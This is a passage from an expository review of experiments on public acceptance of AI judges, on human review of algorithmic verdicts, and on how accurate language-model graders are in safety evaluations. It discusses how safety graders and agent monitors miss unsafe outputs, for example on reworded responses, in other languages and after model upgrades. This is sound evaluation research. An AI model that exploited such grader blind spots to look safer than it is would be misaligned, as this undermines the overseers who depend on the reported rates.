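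*When humans hesitate, do we trust AI?* offers a tentative explanation. A human manager who approves of the refusal may seem to endorse retaliation, while an AI that approves may seem to be applying a rule impersonally. The study did not measure what motives participants saw in either. The asymmetry may also be weaker than it looks, since a clear preference in one condition and none in another does not establish that the two conditions differ.

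Still, people in the experiments showed no sign of avoiding an automated judge when they were unsure themselves, and in one of the two direct comparisons with a human they mildly favoured it. The content of the verdict mattered, as it also did in three experiments on moral and political questions reported in *Intuitive judgements towards artificial intelligence verdicts of moral transgressions*. Participants' reactions to an AI's verdict there depended separately, and to a similar degree, on whether it fitted their own values and on their general attitude to AI. People may well call a verdict accurate because they agree with it, so in such cases perceived accuracy can be a result of acceptance as much as a cause.

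English and colleagues suggest that people might be less accepting of machines in ambiguous cases because they may believe that computers cannot feel doubt and will therefore punish on weak evidence. In the fifth experiment, participants expected the computer to be more ready than the human to act on uncertain evidence, by 0.88 points when the action was a punishment and 0.50 when it was a reward. That would give people a reason to oppose machines deciding doubtful criminal charges, but not doubtful bonuses. The researchers raise this as a possibility and did not test acceptance.

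### What a decisive experiment would have to measure

The equation for acceptance needs a small change to allow for different kinds of case:

acceptance = g(perceived accuracy on this kind of case) + d(this kind of case)

If people accept a machine less on atypical cases, either they think it is less accurate on those cases or their d is more negative there. To tell which, a researcher needs participants to estimate the accuracy of both the human and the machine on typical and atypical cases. Participants should give these four estimates as percentages, and before they say which judge they would accept, so that they don't adjust the estimates to fit their choice. The atypical cases have to actually be atypical, not just labeled that way, and they shouldn't be more emotional or more ambiguous than the typical ones.

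As in the robot-court experiments, relying only on measured beliefs could mislead, so the researcher should also randomly vary what participants are told about the machine's record. Some could be told that it is right on 96% of typical cases and 70% of atypical ones, and others that it is right on 90% of both kinds. If the extra resistance on atypical cases disappears among participants who believe the second record, perceived accuracy explains it. If it persists, d depends on the kind of case.

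In the robot-court study of bail, the gap in acceptance between human and automated judges was about a third of a standard deviation. If that gap doubled on atypical cases, an experiment would need about 1,100 participants, each rating one judge on one case, to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase. Detecting a smaller increase would require many more participants.

None of these studies does all of this. Fujita and Watamura varied rarity but did not ask about accuracy. The medical experiments varied stated accuracy, but only as a single figure for all patients. Loconte and colleagues recorded how far people departed from each of a lie detector's verdicts, but asked them only once, after the task, to compare its performance with a human's. Their answers also show that stated accuracy can have little effect on beliefs. People who used the 89% accurate detector rated it only 0.6 points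 more favourably, on a ten-point scale, than those who used the 54% accurate one.

The loan experiment by Mok, Nanda and Anderson comes closest to answering this question because it measured perceived accuracy and fairness for each case, but it did not vary how unusual the applicants were. Researchers could fill most of this gap by adding a few applicants with unusual financial histories and telling participants how well the model and the analyst had done on such applicants before. The same design would work for studying language-model graders on answers unlike those their developers tested them on.

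## Do hearings, explanations and human review raise acceptance?

A court that wants people to accept an automated judge can change the procedure around it without waiting for a more accurate one. It can let the defendant speak, make the decision easier to follow, or give a human the final say. Each of these raises fairness ratings in experiments. Human review raises them the most, and people seem to care little about how closely the reviewer looks at the case.

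### Speaking to a machine

In the robot-court experiments, John's hearing before the algorithm consisted of speaking to a computer that transcribed his words. According to the story, the algorithm could then evaluate his credibility and emotions. Without a hearing, the judge decided on the file alone.

In the 2021 bail experiment, a hearing raised fairness ratings by 0.287 points on the seven-point scale, about half the gap between the human and the algorithm. The increase did not differ detectably between the two kinds of judge. There was some reason to expect a hearing before an algorithm to be worthless, since arguing with a machine is pointless if it can't respond to reasons. Chen and colleagues cite the legal theorist Lon Fuller, who thought adjudication is distinctive because the affected party takes part by presenting proofs and reasoned arguments.

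Speaking to a machine clearly helps, though perhaps less than speaking to a person. The published regression puts the benefit of a hearing at 0.355 points for the human and 0.226 for the algorithm. The difference of 0.129 could easily be chance, but the smaller 2020 experiment found a difference of 0.337 in the same direction. Averaging the two differences, weighted by their precision, gives about 0.17, with a margin of error that only just reaches zero. The second experiment alone is the cleaner test, because the researchers ran it to follow up on hints in the first.

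It is less clear why the hearing matters. Participants may think that John is treated with more respect if he can speak, or that a judge who has heard him is more likely to decide correctly. In the story, the hearing gave the judge information about John's credibility, which encouraged the second thought. Chen and colleagues' mediation analysis covers only the switch from human to machine, so it can't separate these two explanations.

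### Decisions that people can follow

Half of the participants read that the judge's reasoning was rigorous and easy to understand, because the judge had followed a flowchart that let John or anyone else see how much each factor mattered and how a different fact would have changed the result. The others read that it was rigorous but too complex to describe in simple terms. The understandable version raised fairness ratings by 0.295 points, again with no detectable difference between human and machine judges.

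This kind of explanation shows how the decision-maker got from the facts to the verdict. It differs from a reason for the verdict, which a judge can give without revealing how much weight each factor had.

People who understand how a decision is made can game it, a risk the fairness ratings don't measure. Chen and colleagues imagine a robot judge that fines drivers of flashy cars more heavily because flashy cars tend to go faster. A reckless driver who knew this could paint her red car black and keep speeding. Publishing the method is less risky if the algorithm uses legally relevant facts, such as the speed itself, because drivers can then reduce their fines only by slowing down.

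### Algorithmic offsetting

A machine judge can make up for being a machine by offering something a human judge doesn't, which Chen and colleagues call algorithmic offsetting. The table gives the average fairness ratings implied by their regressions for the bail experiment, assuming that the benefits of a hearing and of an understandable decision simply add up.

| Procedure | Human judge | Algorithm |
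|---|---|---|
| No hearing, decision hard to follow | 4.42 | 3.95 |
| Hearing only | 4.78 | 4.17 |
| Understandable decision only | 4.76 | 4.21 |
| Hearing and understandable decision | 5.12 | 4.43 |

An algorithm with both features gets almost the same rating as a human with neither, and the difference is not significant in a direct comparison. With roughly 630 people in each group, the true difference could still be about 0.2 points either way, which is small compared with the overall gap of 0.578.

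If both judges offer both features, the human scores about 0.7 points higher. Offsetting therefore does not change d, the penalty for being a machine. It helps only where human judges decide without a hearing or without an intelligible method. Chen and colleagues point out that this is common, and that a hearing before a machine may be cheaper to provide than one before a person. A claimant whose alternative is a rushed decision on paper might reasonably prefer the machine, but the comparison is irrelevant to a defendant who would otherwise have had a full hearing before a human judge.

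### A human with the last word

*Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap* (Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 7,651 participants in total. Participants evaluated sentencing, bail and arbitration decisions made by a human, an algorithm, or a human who reviewed an algorithm's recommendation before making the final decision. This hybrid procedure eliminated the fairness gap, even when the human barely scrutinised the recommendation.

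An earlier experiment had compared more degrees of human involvement. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach (2022), in *Fair Governance with Humans and Machines*, described how a public authority might deploy police, admit students to schools or assign refugees to towns. They gave each participant one of four procedures to rate:

- A human analyses the case and decides alone.
- An algorithm assesses the case, and a human always makes a separate analysis before deciding.
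- An algorithm assesses the case, and a human has the final say but usually relies on the algorithm alone.
- An algorithm decides, and no human can override it.

Participants did not learn how any case turned out, so they could not have been reacting to a harsh verdict, as they might have been in John's story. They rated the thorough hybrid fairest and the algorithm alone least fair, with the human alone and the cursory hybrid about equal in between. Thorough review raised ratings more than cursory review did, unlike in the 2026 experiments. But in both, adding a reviewer who did very little raised the machine's rating to about that of a human.

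People thought the thorough hybrid was more accurate, which accounted for its higher rating, but perceived accuracy did not account for the low rating of the algorithm alone. In the equation, a careful reviewer seems to raise acceptance through g, while the mere presence of a human removes a penalty that belongs in d. This mediation evidence calls for the usual caution because nobody randomised what participants believed about accuracy.

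In the 2026 experiments, human review completely closed the gap between human and robot courts among White and conservative participants, but only partly closed it among Black liberals. *Mitigating the Judicial Human-AI Fairness Gap* (2025), the Tinbergen Institute's announcement of a talk on an earlier stage of the work, reports that Black participants saw a smaller gap to begin with, based on an analysis of more than 4,800 observations. Both results are less certain than the main one because the subgroups are smaller than the full sample.

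One possible explanation is that adding a human reassures only people who trust that human. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach cite an experiment that fits this explanation, by Miller and Keiser (2021), in which Black participants preferred red-light cameras to a police officer when a picture suggested that Black citizens were underrepresented in the local police.

### How firm is the hybrid result?

A smaller experiment had similar results. In *AI, Human, and Hybrid Judges*, Demir, Rose and colleagues (2026) told 264 people that a legal decision came from a human, an AI or both together. Participants rated the AI's decision as less fair, both in its procedure and in how it treated the person concerned, and rated the hybrid's much like the human's. If the three groups were equal in size, each had 88 people, and the margin of error for a comparison between two groups is about 0.3 standard deviations,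 only slightly smaller than the whole gap in the robot-court bail experiment. The experiment can therefore support the claim that people see hybrid decisions as fairer than AI decisions, but it can't rule out a sizeable gap between hybrids and humans.

Other researchers have found no benefit. In *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025) mention two earlier studies, one of them partly their own, in which people rated hybrid procedures no fairer than full automation. In one study the human supervised every decision, and in the other only those the AI was unsure about. Perhaps people see a supervisor who steps in only when something looks wrong as less of a decision-maker than an official who receives a recommendation and then decides. That can't be the full explanation, though, because the cursory reviewers in the experiments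 above hardly did more than such a supervisor.

In their own experiment, Yurrita and colleagues did find a benefit from adding a human. They asked 223 people about a city that looks for illegal holiday rentals, using either an AI system alone or an AI system and a human. Participants thought the hybrid was more able and better intentioned, and exploratory analysis suggested that they also thought it had more integrity. Perceived ability and integrity in turn appeared to explain why the hybrid seemed fairer. Since only ability is close to perceived accuracy, accuracy seems to explain just part of the benefit here too. The researchers found no clear effect of whether the system followed fixed rules or used probabilities, or of whether its data were public.

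### Do reviewers catch the machine's mistakes?

People may accept a reviewed verdict because they expect the reviewer to catch errors. To find out whether reviewers actually catch errors, researchers must give them verdicts that are known to be wrong.

*Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) reports a preregistered experiment with more than 1,300 teachers in Greece. Each teacher reviewed student work in their own subject, with a checklist showing which parts of the answer were correct and a mark of 5 out of 10. The researchers attributed the mark at random to an AI or a human colleague. It was always either too harsh, for work that deserved an 8, or too lenient, for work that deserved a 2.

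The teachers then gave their own final mark. The researchers measured how far this mark was from the deserved mark, so a teacher who left the 5 unchanged was off by three points. The news site Silicon Canals gives the averages from the paper's table.

| Suggested mark | Attributed to a human | Attributed to an AI |
|---|---|---|
| Too harsh (5 instead of 8) | 1.38 | 1.58 |
| Too lenient (5 instead of 2) | 1.93 | 1.81 |

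Teachers corrected overly harsh marks less when they thought the marks came from an AI. Goulas and colleagues report that the remaining error was 22% larger, but the averages in the table differ by only 0.20 points, or 14%. The 22% figure matches a regression estimate of 0.30 points, which presumably adjusts for differences between the groups. Random assignment usually keeps such adjustments small, so the size of the effect is less certain than its direction.

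Under either label, teachers removed roughly half of the three-point error, so they did not simply accept the machine's marks. But the rest of the error remained, even though the checklist made the correct mark easy to work out.

When the mark was too lenient, the label made no statistically detectable difference. Teachers left more of the error in place than when the mark was too harsh, whoever had supposedly made it. Silicon Canals notes that the paper does not test this difference between the lenient and harsh versions, and that teachers tended to mark generously in both. Generous marking brings an overly harsh mark closer to the deserved one but keeps an overly lenient mark too high.

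*Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes* (Dolan, 2026) reports that teachers deferred to an AI's harsh marks more than to a colleague's, even though they had a lower opinion of the AI's competence, fairness and accountability than of a human marker's, and most did not want to use it. They seem to have taken the harshness as a sign of rigour, and perceptions of the AI's ability and responsibility explained more than half of the effect. The pattern was strongest among younger, more educated and more technically confident teachers, who might have been expected to be the most critical.

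This is the more worrying direction for students. The programming students in the previous classroom studies most feared that software would reject good work, and a harsh mark is a milder form of the same error. A teacher asked to protect students from that error may correct it less readily because it came from software. But each teacher in the experiment had only one piece of work to consider and no time pressure. Teachers who use a grader for a whole term might learn where it tends to be harsh, or might stop checking its marks.

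### Reviewers who ignore good advice

A reviewer can also make a good verdict worse. In the lie-detection experiment by Loconte and colleagues, laypeople who saw an accurate detector's scores did worse than the detector alone, because they overrode many of its correct accusations. Expertise doesn't necessarily solve the problem. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023), professional radiologists did not perform better on average when they were given AI predictions.

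Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and machine*, reviewed research on AI advice in courts and concluded that the advice has had a modest effect, or none, on judges' pretrial and sentencing decisions. A judge who mostly ignores an algorithm will be about as accurate as she was without it, however accurate the algorithm is.

How much a reviewer helps depends on two rates. Let p be the share of cases the machine decides correctly, c the share of its wrong verdicts that the reviewer corrects, and r the share of its correct verdicts that the reviewer overturns. For yes-or-no verdicts,

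final accuracy = p × (1 − r) + (1 − p) × c

The reviewer improves accuracy only if (1 − p) × c is greater than p × r. A machine that is right 90% of the time leaves the reviewer nine correct verdicts to spoil for every wrong one to fix, so c has to be more than nine times r. The table applies this to 1,000 cases with three invented reviewers.

| Reviewer | Errors corrected | Correct verdicts overturned | Correct verdicts in the end |
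|---|---|---|---|
| Signs everything | 0 | 0 | 900 |
| Corrects 40% of errors, overturns 5% of correct verdicts | 40 | 45 | 895 |
| Corrects 40% of errors, overturns 1% of correct verdicts | 40 | 9 | 931 |

The second reviewer catches 40 mistakes but leaves the court slightly less accurate than if she had approved everything. The requirement also becomes stricter as machines become more accurate. At 95% accuracy, c must be more than 19 times r.

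### Acceptance without accuracy

A reviewer who approves every decision does not improve accuracy. The 2026 experiments suggest that such a reviewer may still remove the whole gap in perceived fairness, because participants responded to the presence of a reviewer and hardly to the amount of reviewing. Chen and colleagues use the term "human-washing" for the danger that nominal oversight could make a flawed algorithmic process look legitimate.

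Human review can also raise accuracy without raising acceptance. In the programming course that Hsu and colleagues studied, staff re-marked every exam answer the software had rejected but never announced it. In the invented class of 200 answers used earlier, the software rejects 65 answers, 14 of which are correct. Re-marking those 65 without error would cut the number of wrong marks from 23 to 9 and raise accuracy from 88.5% to 95.5%. Students who didn't know about the review would have no reason to think the grading was more accurate or to accept it more readily.

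Acceptance thus seems to depend on what people are told about human review, even though accuracy depends on what the reviewers do. To bring acceptance in line with accuracy, an institution could publish how often its reviewers change the machine's verdict and how often an independent check finds those changes correct. A low rate of changes proves little by itself, since the machine may be accurate or the reviewers may not be checking its verdicts.

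### Why people may want a reviewer anyway

People may accept a verdict more readily after human review without overestimating its accuracy. A human reviewer can offer the defendant recourse by hearing objections and changing the result. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation treats human intervention as a safeguard against fully automated decisions, alongside the rights to express one's point of view and to contest the decision. Yurrita and colleagues note that legal scholars also defend human intervention as a protection of human dignity, which has value whether or not the reviewer finds an error.

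Recourse matters most where people can't go elsewhere. A customer who dislikes a bank's software can change banks, but nobody can choose another tax office or criminal court. Public officials also have some discretion to adapt general rules to individual cases. If an algorithm decides first, they can correct for unusual circumstances only afterward, unless someone with authority sees the case in time.

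Such a reviewer may also improve accuracy, because she can know things the machine doesn't. Agarwal and colleagues give this as a reason why full automation may not be best, despite their disappointing result for AI predictions. Many of the Greek teachers similarly said that marking software would not know about learning difficulties or family problems. Human review would help most with the atypical cases discussed in the previous section, if the reviewer recognises them.

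Another reason is responsibility, since a judge who signs the decision can be asked to justify it and may suffer professionally if it is indefensible. But a software recommendation may also give the judge an excuse. If she releases a defendant who then commits a crime, she can point to the recommendation, so following it may become the safe choice for her whether or not it is the right one.

Human review doesn't provide these benefits if the reviewer merely signs off on the machine's output. Under the data-protection rules, as Yurrita and colleagues describe them, the person who intervenes must have the competence and authority to change the output. A clerk with thirty seconds per case may have the authority but can't use it well, and a defendant who believes the clerk has considered her objections is mistaken about the recourse she has. Participants who rated minimal review as highly as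 thorough review may have valued having somebody responsible, or they may have assumed that even a quick look catches serious errors. The ratings alone don't show which, but researchers could find out by also telling participants how many of the machine's errors the reviewer had caught.

The American Arbitration Association, a US organisation that administers private dispute resolution, already offers an AI Arbitrator for construction disputes decided on documents alone. The software drafts an award, and a human arbitrator reviews the draft before issuing a decision. This gives the parties a person who is accountable for the award. The review also makes awards more likely to be correct if the arbitrator fixes more errors than she introduces by overturning sound conclusions.

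## How accurate are language-model graders in safety evaluations?

In a safety evaluation, researchers measure how often an AI system produces something unsafe, such as instructions for a crime. They usually collect thousands of responses, too many for people to read, so a language model prompted or trained as a grader scores most of them. People don't review most of these scores, so the measured rate of unsafe responses depends heavily on the grader's accuracy.

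Good language-model graders agree with people about as well as people agree with each other on familiar material, but several established graders have done little better than chance on some unusual outputs. When unsafe responses are rare, even a grader that is right about 95% of the time can flag twice as many responses as are actually unsafe.

### From a prompt to a reported rate

Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise*, describe a test by government AI institutes and offices from eight countries and the European Union. It followed the usual steps:

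1. The testers assembled prompts in five areas, including violent crime, privacy and attempts to get round a model's safeguards, and translated them from English into nine other languages.
2. Two tested models responded to the prompts.
3. A third model, the grader, received the responses together with a rubric, the written criteria for an acceptable response.
4. For each response, the grader returned a verdict on whether it was acceptable and whether it was a refusal.
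5. The share of acceptable responses became the reported rate.

People also reviewed the responses, and their verdict overrode the grader's when the two differed. Many other evaluations have people check only a small sample.

A grader's accuracy can only be measured against a particular rubric, and rubrics define "unsafe" differently. *When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026) instructs its graders to count incoherent answers as safe. The government testers also required an acceptable response to be relevant, and added a "not applicable" category for odd cases. In *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), an audit of safety graders, human labellers could mark instructions that would fail in practice as harmful, as long as the model seemed willing to help. The same useless answer can therefore be safe under one rubric and unsafe under another.

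In safety evaluation, a false positive is a safe response that the grader marks as unsafe, and a false negative is an unsafe response that it marks as safe.

### What can human labels establish?

Researchers check a grader by comparing its verdicts with reference labels that people give to a sample of responses. For *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026), one person labelled 185 responses without seeing the grader's verdicts. The grader and the person had a Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, of 0.86 on whether a response was unsafe. That is high, but another person might have labelled the responses differently.

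How much people disagree depends on the question. *AgentBoundary* (2026) evaluates AI agents that use software tools. Annotators who rated the same material gave identical scores 91.5% of the time for the risk of the agent's actions, but only 49.6% of the time for its helpfulness. For *BabelSafe* (2026), a multilingual safety benchmark, ten people judged each item against a written rule. Their individual answers matched the benchmark's labels 81.6% of the time overall, and 72.6% of the time for responses written to fall near the line between safe and unsafe. A language model generated those labels, so some of the mismatches may be errors in the labels.

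If 5% of the human labels are wrong, a perfect grader scores 95%, while a grader that makes exactly the same mistakes as the labellers scores 100%.

A fairer standard for a grader is how well people agree with each other. *Chain of Risk* (2026) compared two graders with three people on 80 examples. Grader and human scores had an average correlation of 0.80 for the tested models' written reasoning and 0.82 for their final responses, compared with 0.74 and 0.78 between two people. On this evidence, a grader can take the place of an additional human annotator, though 80 examples are too few to show that it is better than one.

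Raw agreement is misleading when nearly all responses are safe. *Single Canonical Prompts* also compared its grader with a second one from a different company on 250 responses. The two agreed on 95.2% of them, but kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.67. Each grader called about 20 responses unsafe, but they agreed on only about 14 of those. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) recommends chance-corrected measures for this reason. It also found that graders were generally poor at identifying unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance, and better at recognising explicit harms such as violence.

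### RAND's comparison of grading methods

*Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), a study from the US research organisation RAND, compared five grading methods to test whether elaborate instructions make a grader more accurate. The simplest is the single-rubric method, which puts the task, the scoring scale and the response into one prompt and asks for a score. In the others, a language model rewrites the rubric, the grader works through a list of items or weighted sub-criteria, or software tunes the prompt on synthetic examples.

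The measure was the average distance between the grader's score and the human score, as a share of the scale's length:

error = average of |grader's score − human score| / (highest score − lowest score)

One of the four tests used HarmBench, a 2024 benchmark of harmful requests, with responses from 24 models. Three people had marked each response 0 or 1, and Dev and colleagues added the marks to get a score from 0 to 3. The table shows the errors of three of the five models they used as graders.

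| Method on HarmBench | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4.1 mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single rubric | 9.8% | 11.4% | 10.5% |
| Weighted sub-criteria | 23.5% | 21.8% | 19.6% |
| Prompt tuned by software | 46.9% | 11.6% | 13.8% |
| Rubric rewritten by a model | 43.6% | 43.6% | 52.4% |

Prometheus, an older open-source grader, had an error of 34.6%. The single-rubric method reduced this by 21 to 25 percentage points, depending on the model. In a test of AI agents that order DNA sequences, the method reduced the error of a different baseline grader by up to 9 points. RAND's headline range of 9 to 25 points comes from these two results.

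The comparison with Prometheus is weak evidence about rubrics, because Prometheus is built on a weaker model, which Dev and colleagues think is the main reason it did badly. The table's results for GPT-4.1 are more informative about the method, because its error ranged from 9.8% to 46.9% depending on its instructions. That range is much larger than the difference between the three models when they all used the single rubric, so an accuracy figure applies to a model used with a particular prompt.

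Dev and colleagues also compared the single-rubric GPT-4.1 grader with nonexperts, three for school essays and three for biology questions. The grader's error was 3 points lower than theirs on essays and 1.5 points lower on biology, though the biology difference could be due to chance. They estimate that the grader took less than a thousandth of the time and money. They didn't make this comparison on HarmBench, so the study doesn't show that graders match nonexperts at recognising unsafe responses.

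A 9.8% error on HarmBench means the grader's score was off by about 0.3 of one person's vote on average. An evaluator can't tell from this how many unsafe responses the grader missed or how many safe ones it flagged, and needs both numbers to interpret a reported rate.

### Why an accurate grader can double the reported rate

In a hypothetical example, a model gives 10,000 responses, 400 of them unsafe, and the grader flags 90% of the unsafe responses and clears 95% of the safe ones.

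| | Grader flags | Grader clears | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe responses | 360 | 40 | 400 |
| Safe responses | 480 | 9,120 | 9,600 |
| Total | 840 | 9,160 | 10,000 |

The grader is right about 9,480 of the 10,000 responses, so its accuracy is 94.8%. A useless grader that marked every response safe would be 96% accurate. The grader flags 8.4% of responses as unsafe, when the true rate is 4%, and 480 of its 840 flags are wrong. Safe responses outnumber unsafe ones by 24 to 1, so wrongly flagging just 5% of the safe ones produces more flags than there are unsafe responses.

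The same arithmetic applies to people. Human labellers who wrongly called 5% of safe responses unsafe would also add 480 false flags.

False flags become a bigger problem if the evaluation collects many responses to each prompt and counts the model as unsafe on that prompt when the grader flags any of them. If the grader wrongly flags 5% of safe responses and its errors are independent, the chance that it flags at least one of 20 safe responses is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%.

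### Correcting the reported rate

The reported rate can be corrected if the grader's two error rates are known. Sensitivity is the share of unsafe responses that the grader flags, here 0.90. Specificity is the share of safe responses that it clears, here 0.95. Flags come from both kinds of response, so

reported rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives

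true rate = (reported rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the example, this is (0.084 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.034 / 0.85, or 4%. Rogan and Gladen devised the formula in 1978 for imperfect screening tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language-model graders and shows how to calculate a confidence interval for the result.

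The interval matters because researchers have to estimate sensitivity and specificity from human labels. If people label 100 safe responses, a grader with a true specificity of 95% could easily mark 93 or 97 of them as safe. With 93, the corrected rate is 1.7%, and with 97 it is 6.2%. When unsafe responses are rare, most of the uncertainty comes from the specificity estimate, so most of the labels should go to safe responses. In this example, the best split under Lee and colleagues' variance formula is about 17 safe responses for every unsafe one.

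An evaluator who has the human labels may not need the grader. If people label 500 randomly chosen responses and call 4% unsafe, that estimate has a margin of error of about 1.7 percentage points. Using the same 500 labels to correct the grader's 10,000 verdicts gives a margin of about 2.4 points. Lee and colleagues compared the two approaches on votes about which of two chatbot responses was better. None of the seven graders they tried was accurate enough to beat using the human labels directly, though a grader was accurate enough on another benchmark.

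Correcting the grader is easier to justify if researchers can label one sample and reuse it for many tested models. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that reusing the sample requires the grader to behave the same way on every model's responses. The correction formula still works if one model is unsafe more often than another, but it fails if one model's unsafe responses are harder for the grader to recognise.

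Suppose that sensitivity falls to 50% on outputs unlike those in the labelled sample, while specificity stays at 95%. The grader then flags 200 unsafe responses and 480 safe ones, a rate of 6.8%. An evaluator who still assumes a sensitivity of 90% gets (0.068 − 0.05) / 0.85, or 2.1%, about half the true rate of 4%. Accuracy falls only from 94.8% to 93.2%, so an evaluator who tracks accuracy alone could easily miss the change.

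A grader's reported failure rate is harder to correct when it is zero. *Catching One in Five* (2026) studied a grader that monitored AI agents handling transactions and caught only about a fifth of the known patterns of failure. The grader reported a failure rate of 0% for one batch. Scaling up that rate to account for missed failures still gives zero, so only human labels could show how many failures there were.

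### Do graders get worse on unfamiliar outputs?

The drop in sensitivity from 90% to 50% is an invented example, but researchers have measured real drops. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) took 100 responses, half of them unsafe, and had a language model rewrite them in three other styles without changing their meaning. People who labelled the rewritten versions gave them almost exactly the same labels as the originals. The grader released with HarmBench in 2024 missed 12% of the unsafe responses in their original form and 36% in one of the new styles. Another grader, Llama Guard 3, didn't miss more in any of the new styles. Because there were only 50 unsafe responses, the HarmBench grader's increase represents 12 responses, so its exact size is uncertain.

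HarmBench compared its grader with 600 human-labelled examples and tried some changes to the text. These tests could cover only the responses that models gave in 2024, but later evaluations applied the grader to new models and new ways of getting round their safeguards.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* measured the consequences on a larger scale. The researchers took 100 HarmBench requests and tried five ways of getting four open-weight models to comply, including simply asking. They selected responses that StrongREJECT, another grader from 2024, flagged as harmful, and obtained human labels for 6,642 of them. People judged only 1,437 of these (22%) harmful, so nearly four out of five of the flags were wrong. The paper prints the harmful share as 78%, which is the harmless share in its own counts.

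The researchers then tested four other graders, including HarmBench's, on a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses. These graders averaged 53% or 57% accuracy (the paper gives both figures), compared with 50% for guessing. On a balanced set, 57% accuracy means that sensitivity and specificity add to 1.14, so the denominator of the correction formula is 0.14. Dividing by 0.14 multiplies any error in the reported rate by about seven, which makes the correction almost useless.

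The audit labeled only responses that StrongREJECT had already flagged, so these figures don't describe a whole evaluation. They leave out the plain refusals that almost any grader gets right, and they can't show how many harmful responses StrongREJECT missed. The recent general-purpose models in RAND's study did much better on the original HarmBench responses, but none of the audit's four graders was a model of that kind. The difference could come from the graders, the new responses or how the audit selected them, and neither study separates these causes.

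Using several graders may help less than expected. The audit found that the four graders sometimes agreed almost unanimously on the wrong judgment. When three of them misjudged a response, the fourth was right well under half the time, so they evidently tend to make the same mistakes.

### Other languages and longer tasks

A grader validated in English may perform differently in other languages. In the government test, the graders disagreed with human experts most in Japanese and Telugu, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026). Japanese has plenty of training text, so a shortage of it can't fully explain the disagreement. Vij and colleagues mention other difficulties, such as responses that begin with a warning and then give partly harmful instructions. They also note that annotators sometimes changed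 their minds when they saw the same prompt again.

*To Lie or Not to Lie?* (2026) tested whether models would write misinformation. Agreement between its graders and people usually exceeded 85% but was lower and more variable in Igbo. *When Safety Speaks a Language* took a majority vote of three graders and found about 94% average agreement with people across its languages. It checked equal numbers of responses that the graders had called harmful and harmless, so the 94% doesn't measure how many harmful responses the graders would miss in an ordinary evaluation.

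*IndicSafe* (2026), which covers South Asian languages, had 18 bilingual annotators label 3,000 responses. Their agreement with the grader averaged a kappa of 0.64. Giving partial credit for near misses raised kappa only to 0.67, so most of the disagreement remained, although the paper suggests that many of the disagreements concerned borderline cases.

Some researchers never check how accurate their grader is on the responses they are studying. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) describes a study of Arabic responses that relied on about 85% agreement from an English benchmark and compared none of the grader's Arabic verdicts with a human's. Other studies pooled their results across languages, which can hide a grader's poor accuracy in one of them.

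Graders also struggle with records of an AI agent's actions over many steps. In another joint test, the UK's AI Security Institute reports that graders disagreed with people on about 23% of one model's records and 28% of another's. In most languages the graders were more lenient than people because they missed nuances and inconsistencies. This points to low sensitivity in the formula, so the true rate of unsafe behaviour may be higher than reported.

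### Is a grader biased or merely inconsistent?

In *Skewed Score*, Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025) propose using Bayesian generalised linear models to tell whether a grader is consistently lenient or erratic, which a percentage of disagreement doesn't show. The models estimate how much each feature of the grader and the response affects the score, and give a range of plausible values for each effect.

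For marks from 1 to 10, the model assumes that every mark reflects an underlying score on a continuous scale, which cutpoints divide into the ten marks. In the simplest comparison of two tested models,

underlying score = b₀ + b₁ × grader + b₂ × tested model

Here "grader" is +1 for the automated grader and −1 for the human, so 2b₁ is how much more lenient the automated grader is than the human. "Tested model" is +1 for one model and −1 for the other, so 2b₂ is the difference in quality between them. The researcher estimates both from the same data, so they can compare the tested models while allowing for a strict or lenient grader.

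Further terms can show whether a grader is lenient towards one model in particular, such as one from its own developer. For a safety evaluation, this bias is more serious than equal leniency towards every model, which makes them all look safer but usually doesn't change their ranking. The favoured model may rank higher without being safer, and the correction formula then needs a separate sensitivity and specificity for each model.

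In one example from Dubois and colleagues, agreement between human and automated graders is worse than chance. Agreement rises substantially once the researchers subtract each grader's average leniency, so most of the disagreement came from some graders scoring more leniently than others. The examples all use simulated data, so they show that the method can find such biases, but not how common these biases are in real graders.

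### Accuracy belongs to a version

Developers regularly replace their models, and a new version may grade differently. Wolters Kluwer's *The New Arbitrator-Selection Problem in the Age of AI* (2026) reports that researchers gave 99 disputes between a cryptocurrency exchange and its customers to two successive versions of Claude, Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, with identical instructions. The versions agreed on 88. Of the 11 verdicts that changed, 10 switched from favoring the customer to favoring the company.

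If changes in either direction were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance only about 1% of the time. The researchers read the models' explanations and concluded that the newer version required customers to prove more of their case. They work for or help supervise Kleros, a company that resolves disputes with panels of human jurors, so they have an interest in showing that a single AI arbitrator is unreliable. However, they have made their data available.

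The experiment can't show which version was more accurate, because the disputes have no agreed correct answers. The older version was closer to the human jurors in how often it ruled for customers. The two versions disagree on 11 cases, so they can't both fully match the same set of reference labels, and validating one doesn't automatically validate the other.

The number of customer wins fell from 14 to 5 even though agreement was 89%. Unsafe responses are the rare outcome in a safety evaluation, so a similar change in the grader could reduce their reported rate by almost two thirds while the tested model stayed the same. To compare results from before and after an upgrade, evaluators would have to regrade the old responses with the new version and have people label a fresh sample to measure the new version's sensitivity and specificity.

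## Do the findings carry over to safety evaluations?

### Who has to accept the verdict?

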